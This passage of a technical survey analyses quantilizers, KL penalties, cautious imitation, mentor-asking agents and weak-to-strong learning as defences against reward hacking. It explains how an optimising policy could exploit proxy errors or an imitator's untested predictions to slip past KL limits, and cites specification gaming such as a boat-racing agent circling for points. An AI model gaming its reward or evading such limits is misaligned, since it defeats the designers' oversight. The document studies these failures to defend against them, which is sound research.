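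A quantilizer gets the most proxy reward possible without letting any density ratio exceed 1/q. It raises the probability of the best action as far as this limit allows, then the next best, until the probabilities sum to 1. The new policy in the first table of routes, with 36 per cent on the main road, 54 on the canal and 10 on the arcade, has a largest density ratio of 10 and saves 1.48 minutes a trip. A 0.1-quantilizer has the same largest ratio and the same hidden cost of 50 cents, but saves 2.2 minutes.

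If a policy ever takes an action that the demonstrators never take, the adversary can make that action arbitrarily harmful without raising the demonstrators' average harm. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, points out that this counts against a common compromise, picking the single action with the best weighted sum of reward and resemblance to the demonstrations. When actions vary continuously, like the angle of a handlebar, each exact angle has zero probability under the demonstrators, so a policy that always picks one exact angle has no guarantee. That seems harsh, since a real hidden harm would be unlikely to affect one angle but not those close to it.

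Assuming an adversary can also be reasonable when nobody sets the costs deliberately, because optimisation can have much the same effect. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) accept that randomising would not help if faults in the reward fell on random situations. In the examples that worry people, though, the faults are exactly where the reward looks highest, which is where an optimiser goes.

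### Choosing q

Suppose the couriers average a proxy reward of 10 points and a hidden cost of 1 per trip. The highest-scoring half of their trips averages 14 points, and the highest-scoring tenth averages 18.

| q | Average proxy reward | Largest possible hidden cost | Guaranteed true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 14 | 2 | 12 |
| 0.1 | 18 | 10 | 8 |

Moving from copying to the best half gains 4 points and adds 1 point of risk. Moving from the best half to the best tenth gains another 4 points but adds 8 points of risk, which leaves the firm with a worse guarantee than copying.

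When the demonstrators' average hidden cost is known, the best q can be found by starting with the top action alone and moving down the ranking for as long as the next action's proxy reward is higher than the current guarantee. This works because each time the quantilizer admits more probability, the new guarantee is a weighted average of the old guarantee and the proxy reward of what was just admitted. At the junction, the guarantee with the arcade alone is −300 cents. Admitting the canal path, which has a proxy reward of 100 cents, raises the guarantee to 86 cents. Admitting the main road, which has a proxy reward of zero, would lower it again, so the best q is 0.28.

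The best q depends on the hidden cost, which the designer doesn't know. If the couriers' average cost were 0.25 instead of 1, the three guarantees would be 9.75, 13.5 and 15.5, and the firm should choose q = 0.1. If it were 5, they would be 5, 4 and −32, and the firm should just copy. Gillen (2023) argues in *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* that a designer who knows neither the cost function nor how much cost is too much can't use the theorem to set q. Gillen suggests starting from an estimate of the true reward and a bound on how reliable that estimate is, and finds that the best policy is then often still a quantilizer. I think it would be too strong to call this a better starting point for most real tasks, where nobody has such a bound either.

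### When the proxy leaves out good things

Taylor's theorem assumes that everything the proxy leaves out is bad, while Carey allows some of it to be good. An action's hidden effect is its true reward minus its proxy reward, so it can be positive or negative. Suppose that the demonstrators' average hidden effect is at least −k.

If no action has a hidden benefit greater than c, the quantilizer still has the best guarantee, but the guarantee is lower:

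average proxy reward − k/q − c × (1 − q)/q

With k = 1 and c = 1, the guarantees in the last table become 9, 11 and −1. The couriers' average can now mask more harm. For example, if the faster half of their trips had an average hidden effect of −3 and the slower half +1, the overall average would still be −1. A 0.5-quantilizer would keep the harmful half and drop the half that offset it.

The result changes if hidden harm has a limit and hidden benefit has none. Suppose no trip can do more than 5 points of hidden harm, and the best available trip has a proxy reward of 20. Always taking that trip guarantees 15, while copying guarantees 9. If a trip could do 50 points of harm, optimising would guarantee only −30, and copying would be the better choice. Carey proves that a quantilizer between these extremes never has the best guarantee. The proof splits any policy into a part that matches the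 demonstrators and a remainder, and shows that its guarantee is at most a weighted average of the guarantees for copying and for optimising. (Carey states the theorem as though no policy could beat *either* number, which can't be right, since optimising and copying achieve them. The proof only supports a cap at the larger of the two, but that is enough for the conclusion.)

If hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only copying the demonstrators guarantees a limit on losses. Any other policy takes some action more often than the demonstrators do and another less often. An adversary can assign an enormous hidden harm to the first action and a hidden benefit to the second that keeps the demonstrators' average unchanged. The other policy's average loss then has no upper limit.

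An engineer has to ask whether the demonstrators' low-scoring behaviour has some benefit that nobody measures. Perhaps the slow couriers are slow because they chat to customers, and the customers stay with the firm because of it. A quantilizer that ranks trips by speed would remove the chatting, and Taylor's theorem wouldn't account for the loss. I expect this is common wherever people do a job for reasons they have never written down. The theorems don't settle how well quantilizers do in such cases, and in Carey's experiments quantilizers beat optimisers more consistently than they beat imitation.

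### Best of n

Engineers already use best-of-n sampling, a close relative of the quantilizer that draws n actions from the base policy and takes the one with the highest proxy reward. According to OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, it can compete with reinforcement learning despite its simplicity, but it needs more computation each time someone uses the system. With WebGPT, a language model that browses the web to answer questions, the best of 64 answers beat the version that OpenAI had trained by reinforcement learning.

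The expected hidden cost of best-of-n is at most n times the base policy's. Best-of-n can only pick an action that turns up among its n draws, and the chance of a given action turning up is at most n times its chance in a single draw, so the density ratio is at most n. With n = 10, the couriers' policy would send 9.6 per cent of trips through the arcade, just under the limit of 10 per cent.

The KL divergence is at most

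ln n − (n − 1)/n

An action's rank u is the base policy's probability of drawing a lower-scoring action. When there are no ties, ranks under the base policy are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the rank density of the best of n draws, n × u^(n−1), is also its density ratio to the base policy. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over best-of-n draws. Since ln u averages −1/n over those draws, the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 0.64 for n = 4, 1.40 for n = 10 and 3.17 for n = 64.

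Going from 10 draws to 64 roughly doubles the KL divergence but raises the limit on hidden cost more than sixfold. Someone who tracked only the KL divergence would therefore underestimate the increase in worst-case harm.

By the optimality theorem, a quantilizer should do better than best-of-n for the same worst-case cost. The best of ten draws has an average rank of 10/11, or about 91 per cent, while a 0.1-quantilizer, with the same limit of ten times the demonstrators' hidden cost, averages 95 per cent. A quantilizer can match the best-of-ten average with q = 0.18, which lowers the limit to 5.5 times. But best-of-n is easier to run, because it needs only samples and a way to score them. An engineer can approximate a quantilizer by drawing a large batch and choosing at random from the top share of it. This takes many samples when q is small, since a batch of much fewer than 1/q samples will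 usually contain nothing from the top fraction q of the distribution.

### Long tasks

The argument so far concerns one decision. On a trip with 50 junctions, an engineer might use a quantilizer at each one, with a q of 0.9, which looks cautious because it drops only the worst tenth of what the couriers would do. The limits at each junction multiply, so a whole trip can become up to (1/0.9)^50, or about 194, times as likely as it was under the couriers.

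This does damage only if the harm depends on the whole series of choices. Suppose the slowest tenth of choices at each junction includes stopping to rest. If the choices are independent, a courier avoids slow choices at all 50 junctions on only one trip in 194, while the quantilizer does so on every trip. If riding without any rest causes crashes, the couriers' record contains very few of them, and the quantilizer could have 194 times as many.

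If the 50 decisions are instead separate, such as one choice for each of 50 parcels on different days, the hidden costs add up. Each is at most 1/0.9 times what it was before quantilizing, so the total rises by at most about 11 per cent. Most interesting tasks aren't like this. MIRI's summary of Taylor's paper lists repeated games among the settings where ordinary quantilizers behave poorly.

One solution is to rank whole trips and draw from the best tenth of them, which limits the ratio to 10 however long the trip is. This also gains more proxy reward for the same ratio. Suppose a trip's proxy reward is the sum of 50 independent step rewards, each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 point. Drawing from the best tenth of whole trips gains about 12.4 points. Quantilizing each step separately would require q to be 0.955 at every step to keep the ratio within 10, and the total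 gain would be about 5 points.

A gain of 12.4 points is still small for a task this long. Choosing from the best tenth at every step would gain about 88 points, and this stepwise selection is why the trips that offline reinforcement learning stitches together are so good. But it would also allow a density ratio of 10^50. A quantilizer over whole trips can only return trips that some courier might plausibly have ridden from start to finish.

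Everitt and colleagues instead quantilize over *states*. Their learner observes a reward in each state, but the observed reward is wrong in a few corrupt states. It explores until it has visited every state, then picks one at random from those with an observed reward above some threshold and stays there. They assume that the learner can reach and remain in any state, and that good states are plentiful. With rewards between 0 and 1, at least a tenth of states must have a true reward of 0.9 or more, at least a fifth 0.8 or more, and so on.

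If a share p of all states is corrupt, the best threshold is 1 − √p. With p = 0.1 per cent, this is 0.968. At least 3.2 per cent of states then pass the threshold, so at most about 3.2 per cent of those that pass can be corrupt. The learner gets at least 0.968 × 0.968, or about 0.94 out of a maximum of 1. Under the same assumptions, an ordinary reward-maximiser can lose almost all of the available reward, because it goes to the one state with the highest observed reward, which may be corrupt. Everitt and colleagues prove that a learner which treats the observed reward only as evidence about the true reward can lose just as much.

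This theorem does not involve a demonstrator. The assumption that most states are honest replaces the assumption that the demonstrators do little harm, and this new assumption needs its own justification.

In most real tasks, a learner can't find a good state and stay in it. Extending the quantilizer to choose at random among high-scoring policies can fail, because most of those policies may be different routes to the same corrupt state. Everitt and colleagues instead choose among policies that earn their reward in separate groups of states. They prove a bound for this version too, but it is weak when the learner spends most of its time travelling between rewarding states, and they describe the method as unsuitable for practical use.

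In a small test on a grid of 25 squares, one of them corrupt, an ordinary learner's average true reward never exceeded about 0.03. With four good squares, the simple quantilizer averaged between 0.67 and 0.77, depending on the threshold. With only one good square, it averaged 0.38 at a low threshold and 0.05 at a high one, so the assumption that good states are plentiful matters a lot.

Among the later work listed in *Quantilization*, an online reference page, is a 2018 version by Vanessa Kosoy for tasks with many steps. It assumes that the hidden cost is a sum of penalties, each of which depends only on the current state. What matters then is how much more time the new policy spends in each state than the demonstrators did, with later steps discounted. By the adversary argument again, the worst-case cost is the demonstrators' average cost multiplied by the largest of these ratios. The best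 policy is the one that maximises

average proxy reward − demonstrators' average hidden cost × largest ratio of time spent in a state

Under this rule, the bound on hidden cost doesn't grow with the length of the trip. If no state gets more than ten times its usual share of time, the hidden cost is at most ten times the usual. The rule also permits stitching, because nobody needs to have ridden the whole trip. A computer can find such a policy in a reasonable time if we know where each action leads. The policy can depend only on the current state, though it usually has to randomise.

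This result depends on the assumption about penalties. As with stitching at the bridge, the calculation will leave out a courier's exhaustion after 50 junctions without a rest unless the recorded state includes it.

### A few bits of choice

One objection is that a quantilizer is just an optimiser with a narrow output channel. Suppose a computer holds a long random list of strategies drawn from the base policy. The first few multiples of 1/q entries will almost certainly include one from the top fraction q, and specifying its position takes about log₂(1/q) bits. An optimiser limited to that many bits, plus a small constant, can therefore score as well as the quantilizer. The reverse is also roughly true, given a suitable encoding of strategies. According to the objection, anyone who thinks a dangerous optimiser would remain dangerous with such a narrow channel should think a quantilizer is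 dangerous too.

For moderate q, this seems more reassuring than alarming. With q = 0.1 the allowance is 3.3 bits, enough to pick one of ten things a person might have done. Even with q at one in a million, it is only 20 bits. The comparison also covers only the proxy score. If an optimiser's fixed list contains a disastrous strategy that scores highest, the optimiser will choose it every time, whereas a quantilizer makes no strategy more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution. The objection is strong when q is so small that the message could encode a computer program.

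A system that seeks merely good results might still build a full optimiser to get them. MIRI argues that a quantilizer will avoid this if such delegation would be bizarre under the base policy. The theorem implies that a quantilizer delegates at most 1/q times as often as the demonstrators would. This bound gives no protection where people routinely hand such decisions to optimising software.

### Where the base policy comes from

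The theorem takes the base policy as given, and MIRI acknowledges that a lot depends on how designers specify it. A very accurate model of one courier might predict the main road with near certainty, leaving the quantilizer little else to choose from. Designers can restore some variety by pooling many couriers, or by asking what the courier would have done in slightly different circumstances, such as on a colder morning or with the routes listed in another order. However, even a small change in circumstances can sometimes make a choice worse.

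A quantilizer is more dangerous when its model of the demonstrators is inaccurate. Suppose the couriers cross the railway line once in ten million trips, but an imitator trained on too few examples puts the chance at one in 100,000. A 0.01-quantilizer based on that imitator could cross once in a thousand trips, whereas the limit would have been once in 100,000 with the couriers' true policy. The theorem still holds, but its limit is now a multiple of the imitator's hidden cost, which nobody has observed. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) shows that limits on KL divergence have a similar weakness when the base policy is a learned predictor of a trusted policy.

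Treating all possible actions as equally likely isn't a safe substitute. Everitt and colleagues give an example in which one action leads to a good state and many lead to a corrupt one. A random choice among the actions almost always leads to the corrupt state, while a random choice between the two states reaches the good one half the time, so the result depends on whether the designer counts actions or states.

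### How much a factor of 1/q buys

The objection I find hardest to answer is that quantilizers may be safe only where they aren't very useful. If proxy rewards follow a bell curve, the best tenth of the demonstrators' actions averages 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, the best hundredth 2.67, and the best millionth 4.95. Going from the best tenth to the best millionth nearly triples the gain but multiplies the limit on hidden harm by 100,000.

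Repeating quantilization doesn't help. If the output of one 0.1-quantilizer becomes the base policy for another, their limits of 10 each multiply to 100, the same limit as for a single 0.01-quantilizer.

How much this matters depends on the task. If some of the demonstrators' work is already excellent and the aim is to match it every time, q = 0.1 may be enough. Everitt and colleagues describe a boat-racing game where a program learned to circle endlessly and collect points instead of finishing the race. Circling scored only about 20 per cent more than a winning strategy, so they speculate that a quantilizer could give up that 20 per cent and choose from a large range of winning runs. But if a task needs a plan that people would produce once in a billion attempts, the theorem allows a billion times the usual hidden harm, and a harm that people cause once in a billion attempts could happen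 every time.

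## What is proved when the demonstrator is known only through a model

The quantilizer theorem requires the demonstrators' true probabilities. When the demonstrators are people, engineers usually have only a log of their actions, so they train an imitator on it and use that as the base policy. They also tend to subtract a penalty from the reward in proportion to the KL divergence from the imitator, rather than cap the density ratio. Developers commonly fine-tune language models this way. The base policy is a model trained to predict text, and the proxy reward is a second model trained to predict which answers people prefer.

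Optimising an imperfect proxy requires some restraint of this kind. Skalse, Howe and colleagues proved in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) that if a learner may pick any randomised policy, some change of policy that raises the proxy reward will lower the true reward. The only exceptions are when the two rewards rank all policies alike or when one of them is the same for every policy.

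### The penalty and its solution

The learner maximises

average proxy reward − λ × KL divergence from the base policy

where λ is the price of moving away. The best policy has a simple form:

new probability of an action = base probability × e^(proxy reward/λ) / Z

Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Some algebra shows that any policy's score equals λ ln Z minus λ times its KL divergence from this solution, so the solution itself scores highest. For the couriers' junction, with λ in minutes and money in cents per trip, it gives:

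| λ | Main road | Canal path | Arcade | KL divergence | Time saved | Hidden cost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large (copying) | 72% | 27% | 1% | 0 | 29 | 5 | 24 |
| 2 | 47% | 48% | 5% | 0.15 | 58 | 24 | 34 |
| 1 | 22% | 61% | 17% | 0.71 | 95 | 84 | 11 |
| 0.5 | 1.6% | 32.6% | 65.8% | 2.76 | 164 | 329 | −165 |

The net value peaks near λ = 2 and then falls sharply. At λ = 2, the penalised policy takes the arcade 4.8 times as often as the couriers did. A quantilizer that raised the arcade's probability by the same factor would net 81 cents instead of 34, because it would send all the remaining trips along the canal. The penalised policy gets the most proxy reward possible for its KL divergence, but the worst-case hidden cost depends on the largest density ratio.

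*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) shows that the gain in proxy reward is exactly λ times the sum of two KL divergences, one from the new policy to the base policy and one in the opposite direction. At λ = 1 these are 0.71 and 0.60, and the time saved rises by their sum, 1.31 minutes. An engineer can also estimate the gain for a given λ before any training, using only samples from the base policy.

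The same paper shows that errors in the proxy affect the policy's odds through the factor e^(error/λ). Taking the arcade causes €5 of damage, which is worth 10 minutes, so the proxy overrates it by 10 minutes. The odds of taking the arcade over the main road are then 148 times as high as for a policy trained on the true reward at λ = 2, 22,000 times as high at λ = 1 and about 485 million times as high at λ = 0.5.

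One common remedy is to average several proxy rewards. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that the loss from using the average of n proxies shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, provided that the rewards are bounded and that the proxies are independent and right on average. The last condition is the most doubtful. If every proxy measures minutes and none measures damage to shoppers, averaging a hundred of them does not correct the omission. Proxies can also be trained on people's choices between two answers, but these choices show only which answer is better, not by how much, so such a proxy can be very wrong about the reward even when it predicts every choice correctly.

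### What a small average allows

Because the KL divergence is an average, it can be small despite a rare but large departure, as with the railway line. Raising an action from once in a million times to 1% of the time produces a divergence of only about 0.08 nats (units based on the natural logarithm), but it multiplies the harm from that action by 10,000. Making an event of probability p certain requires a divergence of ln(1/p) nats, so a limit of 10 nats can allow an event that happens once in 22,000 attempts to happen every time.

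In long tasks, it is easier to miss that a small allowance per step can permit a large departure from the model at a single step. An allowance of 0.01 nats per step adds up to 10 nats over 1,000 steps, and a policy can use all 10 at once.

One strength of the KL divergence is that it is infinite if the new policy ever does something to which the base policy gives no probability. Some other measures lack this property, such as total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any one event. A limit of 0.01 on total variation distance would let a policy do, on 1% of trips, something the couriers never do. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen and colleagues prove that under such a limit the only actions to gain probability are those with the highest expected proxy reward, which are the ones a designer with a faulty proxy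 has most reason to fear.

### Close to the imitator, far from the person

That strength disappears when the base policy is an imitator, because an imitator gives some probability to actions the person would never take. Suppose the couriers never cross the railway line, but the imitator crosses it on one trip in 1,000. The KL divergence from the couriers to the imitator is only 0.001, which is excellent by the usual measure. A new policy that matches the imitator exactly, including these crossings, has zero KL divergence from the imitator but infinite KL divergence from the couriers.

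Better training reduces the imitator's stray probability in familiar situations. In unfamiliar ones, Cohen and colleagues show that an ideally careful imitator has to leave some there. They study a Bayesian imitator, which works as follows:

1. It starts with a list of all the computer programs that could describe the demonstrators. Each has a weight that halves with every extra bit of length, so that simple descriptions count for more.
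2. Whenever a demonstrator acts, it multiplies each program's weight by the probability that the program gave to that action.
3. It predicts the next action with the weighted average of all the programs.

Suppose a program describes the couriers perfectly, and we add an instruction to do whatever saves the most minutes, starting with the firm's millionth trip. Both programs make the same predictions about the first 999,999 trips, so no record of those trips can count against the altered one. If the extra instruction takes 20 bits, the altered program has about a millionth of the original's weight, no matter how many of those trips are logged.

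A policy can exploit this by waiting for the millionth trip and then doing what the altered program predicts. Its KL divergence from the imitator, summed over all later trips, is at most 20 bits, or about 14 nats. The total stays bounded because the imitator keeps updating. After a few such trips, the altered program has most of the weight and the imitator predicts more of the same behavior. Over 10,000 trips, the average is at most about 0.0014 nats per trip.

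The theorem holds for any proxy reward and any event that has not happened before. Once the event occurs, some policy gets arbitrarily close to the highest proxy reward that the imitator's own predictions allow. The KL divergence this policy needs is bounded by the length of a program that describes the event, the proxy reward and a target for the search, plus a fixed amount for the search itself. The bound does not depend on how cautious the demonstrators are or how long the task is.

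A larger log hardly helps. Events that have already happened no longer count as new, so the policy has to wait for one that takes longer to describe, but simple new events keep occurring. For example, describing "trip number 2^k" takes only enough bits to write down k. Going from a million recorded trips to a trillion doubles k from about 20 to 40, which adds one bit. Cohen and colleagues prove that the length of the simplest description of an event yet to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The KL budget that their argument does not show to be unsafe grows just as slowly.

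How worrying this is depends on the fixed amount. Cohen and colleagues call it small because it covers only a search procedure, Bayes' rule and a few conditions. But if it were even 1,000 bits, the limit would be about 690 nats, and the theorem would not show that a budget of 10 or 20 nats fails. The proof also concerns an imitator that nobody can build, and it matters only where near-maximal proxy reward is dangerous. Their language-model experiment supports part of the argument by showing that a policy can use little of its budget to switch to simple behaviour that people would not show. It doesn't test whether reward-maximising behaviour is simple in this sense.

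### When the proxy is sometimes wildly wrong

A KL penalty can fail even with a perfect imitator if the proxy's errors are occasionally enormous. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, split the proxy reward into the true reward plus an error. The error is heavy-tailed if the chance of a large error falls more slowly with its size than every exponential, and light-tailed otherwise, as with a bell curve.

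Suppose the couriers' stopwatch sometimes jams, and the chance that it overstates the time saved by more than t minutes is 1/t³. Overstatements of more than 1,000 minutes then occur once in a billion trips. If a policy makes them occur on 1% of trips, the average recorded saving rises by at least 10 minutes, and the KL divergence is about 0.15 nats. If it instead causes overstatements of more than a million minutes on one trip in 100,000, the average still rises by at least 10 minutes, but the KL divergence is only about 0.0003 nats.

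Kwa and colleagues prove that this holds for every heavy-tailed error. For any target, however high, and any nonzero limit on KL divergence, however small, some policy reaches the target within the limit. When the KL divergence is near zero, the policy rides almost exactly as the couriers do. If the true reward is light-tailed, the policy's true reward then can't be noticeably higher than theirs, so the apparent gain is all error. For comparison, raising the average of a bell curve with a standard deviation of one minute by 10 minutes requires a KL divergence of 50 nats.

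If the error and the true reward are both light-tailed and independent of each other, the true reward rises with the proxy as λ falls, and it rises without limit if it is unbounded. The proof depends on independence, which is a strong assumption. Kwa and colleagues show that it isn't enough for errors to average zero at every level of true reward. In their example, true reward follows a bell curve, and errors occur only on trips within one standard deviation of the mean. Very high proxy scores then come almost entirely from these ordinary trips with large positive errors, so selecting for high scores never raises the average true reward much beyond one standard deviation above the mean.

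The existence of a bad policy doesn't mean that training will find it. Kwa and colleagues also found that the reward models they examined looked light-tailed, so they attribute the over-optimisation that others have observed to errors that depend on the true reward. A designer can rule out heavy tails by capping the proxy reward, but a cap works poorly where real outcomes are extreme. A trading program with capped rewards, for example, would be penalised no more for a ruinous loss than for a large one.

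A quantilizer doesn't solve the problem either. Kwa and colleagues also analyse this kind of policy, which draws at random from all actions that score above a threshold. If the errors are independent and sufficiently heavy-tailed, the policy's average true reward falls back to the base policy's as the threshold rises.

### Penalising the ratio itself

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) replaces the KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence, which is the ratio of the new policy's density to the reference policy's, averaged under the new policy, minus 1. Raising an action's probability from one in a million to 1% adds about 100 to the chi-squared divergence and 0.08 to the KL divergence. The paper applies the chi-squared divergence to how often a policy visits each combination of state and action, not just to the choices it makes in each state.

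Their theorem assumes that the proxy and true rewards have a positive correlation r over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Then

true gain/σ ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain/σ′ − √((1 − r²) × chi-squared divergence)]

where gains are relative to the base policy, and σ and σ′ are the standard deviations of the true and proxy rewards under it. At the couriers' junction r is about 0.54. In cents per trip, the formula gives:

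| Policy | Chi-squared divergence | Guaranteed gain | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36% main road, 54% canal, 10% arcade | 1.26 | 0 | 0 |
| Always the canal | 2.70 | 11 | 76 |
| 0.1-quantilizer | 3.00 | 25 | 36 |
| Always the arcade | 99 | −491 | −324 |

These guarantees are of a useful size, unlike many in this field. But they depend on r, which nobody can know without knowing the true reward. An engineer could estimate r by asking people to score a sample of the couriers' trips. However, a sample is likely to miss the rare actions that do the damage. In a sample of 100 trips, there is a 37% chance that none goes through the arcade. The proxy and true rewards would then agree perfectly on the sample, r would appear to be 1, and the formula would give a penalty of zero.

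Measuring the states a policy visits matters on long tasks, because small changes in action can add up. Laidlaw and colleagues give the example of a policy that gives a patient slightly less insulin than normal each time. Each dose looks almost identical to normal treatment, but the patient's glucose gradually moves far outside the healthy range. They prove that nearly every penalty based only on actions fails to give a lower limit on the true gain.

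Comparing how often two policies visit each state takes more computation than comparing their action probabilities. An engineer can read action probabilities directly from a language model, but has to estimate how often a policy will visit each state. Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network to tell the two policies' visits apart and use its output to estimate how much they differ, so in practice the guarantee depends on how accurate that estimate is.

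### Asking when the models disagree

All these methods require the learner to act, even where the log doesn't help it choose an action. Another option is to let the learner hand the decision back to a person.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, start from a Bayesian imitator but use its list of models differently. The imitator keeps the models with the most weight, gives each action the *lowest* probability that any of them gives it, and asks the demonstrator to act with whatever probability is left over. Suppose it has kept three models of a courier at some junction:

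| | Main road | Canal path | Railway line | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% | 30% | 0% | |
| Model B | 60% | 39% | 1% | |
| Model C | 80% | 15% | 5% | |
| Imitator | 60% | 15% | 0% | 25% |

If the correct model is among those the imitator keeps, the imitator is never more likely to take an action on its own than the courier is. It can't cross the railway line if the courier never does, even when other models predict that the courier might. As the courier answers more questions, the models' predictions converge, and the imitator asks less often.

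Cautious imitation also repairs the KL penalty. Cohen and colleagues point out that if the imitator's probabilities are never above the demonstrator's, a policy's KL divergence from the demonstrator can't be larger than its divergence from the imitator. A budget measured against the imitator therefore holds against the demonstrator too. The learner can then pursue reward beyond the demonstrator's level but can't do anything the demonstrator would never do. It can still do things the demonstrator does once in a million times, at a KL divergence of 0.08 nats. Sometimes no policy fits within the budget, so the learner must be free to stop and ask.

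The proof requires the true demonstrator to be exactly one of the models on the list, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda concede is unrealistic in many settings. The designer must also choose a cut-off α. A model stays if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the models ranked above it. The chance that the correct model ever drops out is at most α/w, where w is its starting weight, so the designer has to set α much smaller than w without knowing w.

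A small α is expensive. The theorem limits the sum, over all time, of the cube of the probability of asking to at most

number of actions × (24/w + 12)/α³

This makes the imitator ask less often over time, but the limit on how many times it asks is enormous. In the paper's toy example, an imitator learns to choose restaurants for a travel agency's three fussy clients, with about half a million models, 17 possible actions and an α of 10^−14. If all the models start with equal weight, the limit is about 2 × 10^50. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the imitator asked about 487 times on average, out of some 12,300 requests for a restaurant, and no client ever quit.

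A further theorem shows that events which are unlikely under the demonstrator stay unlikely under the imitator. It covers worlds that never restart, whereas earlier theory assumed that the learner could start again after each failure. But the theorem's upper limit on an event's probability under the imitator falls only with the cube of the logarithm of its probability under the demonstrator. In the travel agency example, the limit drops below 100% only for events whose probability under the demonstrator is less than one divided by a number with more than 10^19 digits, so the useful guarantee is the one for things the demonstrator never does.

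### A cautious planner with a mentor

The imitator just described aims only to match the demonstrator. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, design an agent that also observes rewards and can do better than its mentor, a person who acts for it when asked. The agent weights models of the *world* by how likely they are, and selects the most likely ones until they hold a share β of the total weight, such as 95%. It then chooses the plan whose lowest value under any of the selected models is highest. It asks the mentor to act if the mentor's way looks sufficiently better, or if every plan has a worst-case value of zero.

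One can prove that the agent's expected future reward eventually becomes at least as high as it would be under the mentor's policy, while the probability that the agent asks the mentor goes to zero. The agent's expected reward can also end up higher than the mentor's. In one example, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose heads or tails, and heads gives twice the reward. The agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time.

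The safety theorem concerns events that have never happened. For each model of the world, the list also contains an altered version that is identical until some event occurs, after which the reward is zero forever. Nothing in the record can rule out the altered version as long as the event hasn't happened. The argument against the KL penalty used nearly the same construction, in which an untested possibility made a strange action look permissible. Because this agent plans for the worst case, the untested possibility instead makes causing the event look worthless, so the agent does something else or lets the mentor decide.

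It's enough that the mentor's own behaviour doesn't cause the disaster. Nobody has to describe the disaster or even recognise it as bad. The mentor doesn't have to spot danger in the agent's plans, because the mentor acts instead of approving proposals. This avoids the problem of the million lines of code that no supervisor can check.

The probability that the agent is ever the first to cause a given event is at most

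(1 − β)/(c × w)

where w is the starting weight of the true model of the world and c is the relative weight of its altered version. If w is one in a million and c is one in 1,000, limiting the risk to 1% requires a β of 99.999999999%. The worst case then covers an enormous number of models. The proof needs the true world to be on the list, and the method is practical only when the list is very simple. The results about performance hold only in the limit, with no estimate of how long the agent will take or how often it will ask along the way.

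The agent also can't tell good new events from bad ones. A β high enough to stop it from being the first to cause a crash will also stop it from being the first to try an equally simple improvement. It can beat the mentor by choosing better among things that have happened before, as it does with the coin, but the mentor has to introduce anything new.

### How many questions safety takes

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) gives explicit rates without using the list of weighted models. At each step the learner sees a situation, then either acts or asks a mentor what to do. Each action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the learner's success is the product of these chances over all T steps. The learner never observes these chances, so it can learn only from the mentor's answers.

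The first result is that a learner cannot, in general, avoid catastrophe while rarely asking its mentor for help. If the share of steps on which it asks goes to zero, then in the worst case its chance of causing a catastrophe approaches 100%, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. The proof divides the possible situations into more sections than there are questions, and makes the right action in each section unrelated to the right action in any other. With 10,000 sections, 1,000 questions and a million steps, for example, the learner must guess in at least 9,000 sections. Even if no single wrong guess carries a risk above one in 20,000, its chance of getting through all million steps without a catastrophe is below one in 50,000.

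Two assumptions make the task possible. The mentor's policy must come from a known class that is simple enough to learn in ordinary settings where mistakes do little harm. And what the mentor does in one situation must be nearly as safe in similar ones, with the added risk at most proportional to the distance between the situations. The learner follows whichever candidate policies have best matched the mentor's answers. It asks the mentor at random now and then, and also whenever it has not seen the mentor choose its intended action in a similar situation.

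With n features to describe each situation, the learner's extra risk over the mentor shrinks roughly in proportion to T^(−1/(2n+1)), and the number of questions grows roughly as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). For a million steps, leaving out constants and logarithms, this gives:

| Features | Extra risk | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 100,000 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 370,000 |
| 10 | 0.52 | 720,000 |

With ten features, reducing the extra risk to 0.01 would take about 10^42 steps. Real situations have far more than ten features, though a good description might need only a few to place similar cases close together.

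The learner also needs a lot of computation, because it keeps a weight for every policy in a finite set that approximates the whole class, and updates the weights whenever it asks at random. The paper's upper limit on the size of this set is (41/ε)^d for one kind of class, where ε is the precision and d measures how varied the class is. For a single feature, a million steps and d = 10, the limit is about 10^56 policies.

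Plaut and colleagues do not assume that a list of candidate models includes a correct model of the whole world. However, their guarantee is only relative to the mentor, so it ensures nearly equal safety but does not ensure better performance. They leave open whether a learner can also earn close to the highest possible reward when some actions are irreversible, while needing the mentor less and less.

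## What is proved about strong students of weak teachers

A learner that asks a mentor for help treats the mentor's answers as correct. Many supervisors make mistakes, but a model trained on their answers is sometimes right more often than they are. Burns and colleagues, who observed this weak-to-strong generalization in language models, explained informally that the large model already has the skill from its earlier training on text, and the weak supervisor's labels only show it which task to do. The theorems make this explanation precise in simplified settings, where a teacher model labels a set of examples and a student model trains on those labels without access to ground-truth labels.

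*Weak to Strong Generalization*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, compares this to learning from a textbook full of typos. A reader who considers only grammatical sentences can't reproduce the typos, so they learn roughly what a corrected book would have taught. All the theorems require a similar condition that makes the teacher's mistakes harder for the student to copy than its correct answers.

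### The misfit theorem

The clearest result, by Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, is about predicting numbers. Error here means the average squared difference from the truth. The misfit is the average squared difference between the student's predictions and the teacher's that remains after training. If the truth is one of the functions that the student could have learned, then

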